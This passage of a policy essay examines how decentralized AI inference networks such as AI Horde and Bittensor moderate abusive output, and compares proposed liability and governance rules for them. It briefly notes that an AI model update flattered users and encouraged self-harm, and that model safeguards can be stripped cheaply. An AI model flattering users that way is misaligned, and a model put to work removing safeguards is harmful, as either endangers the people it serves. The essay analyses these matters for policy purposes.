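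One reader objected that volunteers should decide for themselves whether to use the filter. The founder answered that volunteers run "very real risks" if someone finds such images on their machines, and called this an existential risk for the project. The filter is therefore compulsory on the public service, but the founder added that, because the software is free, people may run their own uncensored version.

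Volunteers decide which models to host, and they can refuse all adult images or list words that they never want in sexual prompts, as dbzer0's *NSFW filter is back!* explains. They cannot refuse a particular person, because the dispatcher does not show them who sent a request. A volunteer who notices a pattern of disturbing prompts has to ask the dispatcher's operators to find the account.

### How Bittensor can stop paying

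Bittensor's blockchain processes payments but not prompts, so its insiders control money rather than content. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, last edited in March 2026, describes how validators punish a subnet. They assign the entire score to a key belonging to the subnet's owner instead of scoring the miners' work, and the blockchain then withholds the miners' pay and gives it to nobody.

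The blockchain pays validators less when their scores differ from those of the majority, measured by the tokens behind each validator. A large enough group can therefore push validators who disagree to match its scores.

The punishment takes away the miners' 41 percent of the subnet's new tokens. Learn Bittensor's *Miner Burn* adds that the subnet also loses part of its TAO. The miners' machines still work, but few people would rent expensive graphics cards to serve strangers without pay.

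The draft code forbids subnet owners to "enable, tolerate, or monetize" criminal activity, such as malware, CSAM and botnets (groups of hijacked computers). It does not mention fake nudes of adults. Another clause advises caution about designs that "create legal exposure for participants", but doesn't specify which ones. That clause might justify requiring filters, or requiring that miners be unable to read prompts. The code is unofficial, each validator decides for itself whether to follow it, and in March the entry on where to report a subnet still read "TBD".

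The people who hold Bittensor's administrative keys can also stop the network from adding TAO to the shared pool where people trade it for a subnet's own token. Bittensor's developer page *set-subnet-emission-enabled* documents this switch. Miners still receive the subnet's token, but its price loses an important source of support.

In April 2026 Covenant AI, a large subnet developer, left Bittensor and accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending its payments. Steeves replied that he could not suspend them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). About six weeks later he announced that the network would begin blocking payments to some subnets on May 26. His statements may be compatible, since several people hold the keys jointly and he may be unable to act alone.

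TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week* lists the four kinds of subnet that he had in mind:

- subnets that had long withheld all their miners' pay and had no plan to attract miners
- subnets without any code whose owners were paying themselves
- abandoned or unclaimed subnets
- subnets that manipulated the formula for dividing new TAO

None of the four is about what a subnet produces. *Bittensor Cleans House* reports that the check became a weekly review and affected more than 50 subnets, mostly because they had no working code or no miners. Steeves described the blocks as temporary until a voting system could replace them. According to TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor's Governance Evolution Matters*, Travis Millott, a supporter of the network, worried that they would become permanent and wanted the power to expire on a fixed date.

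The core team has also acted against theft. In July 2024, someone stole 32,000 TAO, worth about $8 million, from a user. Within 35 minutes of the first transfer, the team had put the validators behind a firewall and the blockchain into a safe mode, according to the times given in CryptoSlate's *Bittensor proposes burning 10% supply to stabilize TAO following $8 million exploit*.

Every publicly reported use of these powers concerns theft, cheating or inactivity. Even Crucible Labs, a validator with a written policy on when it will act against a subnet, is concerned with miners who exploit flaws to earn more. No subnet seems to have lost its payments under the clause on CSAM. Perhaps none has deserved to, but validators who score speed and accuracy might not notice one that did.

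There is more evidence of action against unlawful output outside Bittensor than within it. AI Horde blocks images every day, and Civitai deleted models that people used to make fake nudes. The *2025 Impact Report* from Thorn, a child-protection group, relays AI companies' statements that they removed hundreds of models built to create child abuse imagery.

### Can a filter make its operator more liable?

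A filter prevents some harm, but it also shows what its operator can stop. This matters most for vicarious copyright liability, which falls on someone who profits directly from infringement and could have prevented it. A film studio suing over AI Horde could argue that software that can recognize a child in a picture could also recognize a cartoon character. The founder has offered donors priority in the queue, and the studio might call the donations a financial benefit.

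The founder's writing would help both sides. In one post, the founder compares AI Horde to BitTorrent and writes in capital letters that "we do not control how others integrate" with it, but makes an exception for a few essential rules, including the CSAM filter.

Filtering also lets operators see what users are attempting. AI Horde records attempts that its filter blocks, so the people who run it can learn which accounts are trying to make abuse images. US providers must report apparent CSAM that they know of, but they need not search for it. Chutes promises to report such material but disclaims any duty to monitor. An operator who doesn't monitor will have fewer reports to file and can more easily deny knowing what a customer did.

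Refusing to filter is still poor protection. Courts faulted Napster and Kazaa's Australian owner for not using the control they had, and the lack of a filter was part of the evidence in *Grokster*. Under the new EU bans, failing to include safeguards can itself be a violation. The Amsterdam judges excused Kazaa because it could not comply, but that defense is available only to people who lack control, such as the designers of Petals. A gateway operator who can see prompts has control even without using it, so the defense does not apply.

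The studio's argument against AI Horde is also weak because a filter for abuse images does not prove that the operator could reliably detect copyright infringement, which may depend on a license that software cannot identify from the picture. The filter probably does weaken the defense somewhat in a copyright case. But without it, volunteers would risk having abuse images on their own machines and facing a criminal investigation, so the founder's choice seems right even from a purely selfish point of view.

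Bittensor's keyholders have less to lose by acting, because they already showed their control when they stopped payments to more than 50 subnets for having no code or no miners. If a victim sent them proof that a subnet was producing fake nudes and they kept paying it, they could hardly claim in court that they had no power to stop the payments.

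## What rules have been proposed, and what would each cost?

Most of the rules that people have proposed for open AI models concern those who publish the models or the companies that serve them. Few advocates had decentralized networks in mind. Three imaginary cases help to compare what each rule would achieve:

- **The company** is a Delaware corporation that runs a gateway to a decentralized network. It offers several unrestricted models and lets people sign up with only a username.
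- **The developer** lives abroad, alters models so that they refuse nothing, and posts the weights for free under a pseudonym.
- **The hobbyist** owns one graphics card, uses an altered model at home to write violent fiction, and lends the card to AI Horde at night.

### What a regulator could monitor

Ansari rates twenty ways of governing AI at the moment it answers a request. Fifteen rely on technology that big providers already use every day, such as metering each customer's usage, filtering outputs and suspending accounts. Thirteen of the twenty are rated adequate against a user with few resources, but none is rated adequate against a government that runs its own servers. The ratings are mostly one person's judgment. They rest on documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so they describe what a company can do with traffic that passes through its own systems.

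In a decentralized network, that company is the gateway. It can record which account sent each request, when, and which model processed it. Account limits, suspensions and separate filters also still work after someone alters a model.

Ansari points out that rules about where a request may run lose force when machines in several countries each hold a fragment of the model, as in Petals. But protected hardware of the kind Chutes uses could prove to a regulator that a node runs an approved filter, without revealing what anybody asked. In May 2026, none of the four big providers offered such proof through its ordinary inference service.

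When the hobbyist writes fiction at home, there is no gateway or network to monitor.

### Duties on gateways and commercial hosts

Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that companies that distribute open models commercially should be held responsible for foreseeable harm if they lack adequate safeguards. The proposal covers cloud providers and hosting platforms, and would presumably include gateways. A host can filter a model it did not make. Google, for example, checks for suspected CSAM in images that its cloud customers send to Anthropic's models, in addition to Anthropic's own checks.

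Some American states now write such duties as product-safety rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* cites California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis. The law regulates the service's design rather than making the operator liable for a particular harmful sentence, so it avoids much of the argument over section 230. The EU already requires safeguards against sexual deepfakes and CSAM.

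The main drawback is the loss of privacy. A filter has to scan the prompt or the picture, and people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces. Ansari thinks that monitoring individual requests is closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that the extent to which privacy law permits it is unsettled. Supporters can argue that a filter running inside protected hardware could block a picture without storing it or showing it to anyone. That would reduce the privacy problem, but the filter would still block some lawful pictures, as AI Horde's did.

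The burden on lawful users also depends on what the filter has to block. A duty to block only images that are illegal in themselves would hardly affect a novelist or a security tester, but a duty to block dangerous text would affect both, because the same attack code can serve a tester and a thief. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists vulnerability research among the benefits of open models, since defenders can run them on their own machines instead of depending on a few providers.

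Some customers would move to a gateway abroad, but past shutdowns suggest that many casual users would not follow.

### A safe harbor for node operators

Legislators could also reward node operators for taking precautions. An operator who ran an approved filter, or who promptly stopped hosting a model after a valid notice, would not owe damages for what strangers generated.

The closest precedents come from other parts of AI policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that look for their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for bad faith. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which concerns AI agents, would expose an operator to unlimited outside liability only when the agent runs outside limits that others have approved and can verify. Both ideas would suit a Chutes miner, who could prove that the machine was running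 the filter. The bad-faith exception would deny reduced penalties or immunity to a volunteer who chose a model made for abuse.

External filters are hard to enforce because the operator controls the machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes them as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Protected hardware makes disabling them harder, but it is mostly data-center equipment that hobbyists do not own.

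Random checks are an alternative. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a peer-to-peer inference market in which nodes issue a receipt for each job, face occasional audits, and are paid late so that a node caught cheating can lose its earnings. The audits would test whether a node ran the model honestly, but an auditor could use a similar method to test the filter. AI Horde's volunteers have no earnings to withhold, but they could lose the safe harbor.

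Notices would reach the right node operator only if the gateway recorded which node handled each job and forwarded the notices. Volunteers are also in no position to judge legal complaints. The rule would place almost no burden on the hobbyist if it accepted the network's standard filter and let the dispatcher's operators handle notices.

### Liability for altering or distributing models

One person can remove a model's safeguards once and supply the altered model to thousands of users. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. Holding the person who altered the model liable would therefore address the problem near its source.

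A carelessly written rule against weakening a model's safeguards would also apply to people who meant no harm. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that further training on harmless, commonly used data can weaken safeguards by accident. A hospital that adapted a model to its own paperwork could become liable without noticing that the safeguards had weakened. Requiring intent would protect the hospital, but not a researcher who removes safeguards on purpose to measure the danger. Tse and colleagues want developers to run that kind of test before release, so the law would need an exception for research.

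Intent is easier to judge when someone trains an image model to undress people than when someone makes a text model answer every question. A rule covering only the first kind of model would also leave most fiction writers and security testers unaffected.

Rules would be difficult to enforce against a developer abroad. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although their license prohibited it. Software can sometimes trace an altered model back to the original, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping how all the models in a library are related would take millions of comparisons. Even a perfect match would identify only the original model, not the person behind the pseudonym.

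Model libraries are easier to find. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes Hugging Face as approaching an "obligatory passage point" for people who run models at home, partly because popular programs load models directly from it. Requiring libraries to remove models built for abuse would make those models harder to find, though existing copies would remain.

### Liability shields for open-source developers

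Other proposals would reduce liability. According to Gomes, a 2025 paper by Wong for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes giving developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools, broad protection when other people misuse them. Developers of higher-risk models would presumably get less protection.

Illinois legislators have considered SB 3444, a bill OpenAI supports that would limit AI developers' liability for catastrophic harm. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would protect developers who publish safety reports and have not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or the development of weapons of mass destruction. A fake nude picture of a neighbor falls far below those thresholds, so the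 bill would have little effect on most victims of an inference network.

The White House has proposed a broader framework that, as Proskauer describes it, would limit the penalties states can impose on developers when third parties break the law with their models. In *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying, "This is Mad Max for the AI industry."

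The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill with the opposite aim. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, meaning victims would not have to prove carelessness. The institute argues that this would give developers a reason to make models safe before release instead of after a disaster.

Supporters of liability shields can fairly argue that nobody can control a copy on someone else's computer, and opponents can reply that the developer chose to publish the model. Making the shield depend on safety tests is a reasonable compromise, but an original model's test results are weak evidence that altered versions are safe. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. The shield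 should therefore cover only the version that the developer tested, and anyone who alters the model should have to qualify separately.

### Identifying the buyers of computing power

Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari discusses, want the US government to require companies that sell computing power for advanced AI to know who their customers are, as banks must. Rules against money laundering are a somewhat encouraging precedent, since they have spread to more than 200 jurisdictions over thirty years and show that businesses can check customers on a very large scale.

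Identity checks suit training better than inference. A company that trains a large model rents many machines for a long time, whereas inference consists of a great many small requests, many of them sent by other programs. It is also unclear who the seller is in a decentralized network. Miners sell computing power to strangers, but few people would want to send a passport to an anonymous miner. The duty to check would have to fall on the gateway, which could check its users, and on the cloud companies that rent machines to node operators.

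Requiring customers to identify themselves would burden people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a woman asking how to leave a violent husband or a security tester working on a client's unpatched software. A rule that covered only customers who rent many data-center cards would exempt them, but it would also exempt a man who orders thirty pictures of his neighbor's daughter. Such a threshold would therefore work much better against large operations than against intimate crimes that need very little computing.

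Ansari adds that financial rules remain effective despite evasion only because countries coordinate enforcement. Without such coordination for AI, the company's customers could switch to a foreign gateway with no requirements.

### Controls built into hardware

Gomes would put more of the controls in chips. The best-known design, FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), adds a tamper-proof enclosure and a processor that checks whether the chip's owner is following agreed rules. Gomes suggests starting with three:

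- Chips would log every training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models would run only on verified machines, so that nobody could secretly copy them.
- Chips would check in regularly with an authority and lose some of their capability if they failed to.

These rules would barely affect the three cases. Altering a small model takes far too little computing to count as a large training run, and the hobbyist's existing card has no such processor. Gomes accepts that old chips will remain in use for years, but argues that coverage would grow as people replaced them, as happened when countries phased out leaded gasoline. Casper and colleagues, however, think tying models to particular hardware could help only in niche applications.

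Letting a government switch off chips poses a much larger risk to civil liberties than a filter at one gateway. The government could also use that power to stop research it dislikes or shut down a competitor of a favored company. Gomes proposes requiring several parties to approve any restriction, as with the locks on nuclear weapons, along with public logs, expiry dates and a formal role for civil society groups. These precautions are sensible but depend on cooperation from the governments whose power they would limit. The risk seems too great if the aim is to stop fake nudes, whether or not such controls are justified for the largest training runs.

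### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends offering it first through a controlled service and publishing the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged after a sufficient time. Casper and colleagues illustrate the reason with two OpenAI models. In 2025, the company restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because anyone can download that model's weights.

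Tse and colleagues, from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model in full only if the risk stays acceptable after someone strips its safeguards. Access to yellow-zone models should be restricted or gradual, and red-zone models should stay unpublished. Toh and Jain would have regulators, not developers, assign the levels. They would still accept anonymous use at the lowest level, but nobody could download the most capable models.

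The framework's example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which selected security partners tested before the company widened access and finally published the weights. Abliteration.ai now sells access to an altered version. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not prevent alteration once the weights are out. Removing dangerous material from the training data lasts longer, because the model never learned knowledge that an alteration could unlock. Casper and colleagues find that filtering the data works better for whole technical subjects, such as dangerous biology, than for a model's general willingness to refuse.

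Gomes argues against restricting access. By a 2024 count, only 30 countries had public cloud regions with the processors needed for AI, so open weights are often the most practical way for other countries to run AI under their own control. Restrictions may also push people toward services that nobody oversees. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

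Neither example shows what happens when a developer withholds a model. The growth of AI Horde after Google's Colab banned Pygmalion is a closer parallel, and it supports Gomes. But Gomes accepts limits on extreme capabilities, and most advocates of staging want to publish the less capable models. The typical unrestricted model is small enough to run on a home computer, so it would probably stay available under either approach.

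### Prosecuting users and leaving tools alone

The simplest policy is to punish the person who requests an unlawful picture or uses a model to commit fraud, without regulating the software. The White House framework partly follows this approach by limiting developers' liability for other people's crimes. The policy protects every lawful use of an unrestricted model and places no burden on volunteers. It can also protect privacy better, because a warrant for one suspect's records exposes fewer people than a filter that scans everyone's prompts.

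But the police must first find the user. A company that sees its customers' images can report them, as xAI does. A gateway operator who has only a username and cannot read prompts has far less to report, and nothing is reported from the hobbyist's computer at home. Tse and colleagues add that people who run a model themselves can remove the hidden marks that label AI-generated content.

Supporters can answer that investigators have long caught people through the images they share, the devices they keep and the victims who recognize them. But these methods work best after the harm has happened. They also bring victims little compensation, since a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate seldom has money to pay damages.

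### The three cases compared

| Proposal | Registered gateway company | Anonymous developer abroad | Hobbyist with one card | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on gateways and hosts | Strong effect: it has accounts, money and an address | Loses some outlets for altered models | None at home | Privacy of prompts |
| Safe harbor for node operators | Must pass on notices and keep node records | None | Protection when lending the card | Wrongly blocked images; some work for volunteers |
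| Liability for altering or distributing models | Strong effect if it alters or distributes them | Liable on paper; libraries can remove the files | None unless they publish a model | Less research and sharing |
| Shields for open-source developers | Little, unless it also develops models | Little, since few victims could sue anyway | Protection if they publish a low-risk model | Victims lose a possible defendant |
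| Customer identification | Must check its users | Little: altering a small model needs no large rental | None at home | Anonymity |
| Controls in hardware | Possible later, through new data-center chips | Almost none | None on the existing card | State power over computing |
| Staged release | Gets the most capable models later or not at all | Must wait for the weights | Little, since small models stay open | Slower research; dependence on foreign providers |
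| Prosecuting users | Must hand over records it has | None, unless they commit the crime themselves | Only if they commit a crime | Harm comes first; little compensation |

Rules aimed at the company could also affect Haidra, the non-profit behind AI Horde, which might not be able to check identity documents or answer every notice within hours. Legislators could exempt non-commercial services, as the EU does for free software in its product liability rules, but that exemption would also cover the developer who posts altered models for free. Requiring exempt services to run a filter for illegal images would better separate Haidra from that developer, because AI Horde already has such a filter.
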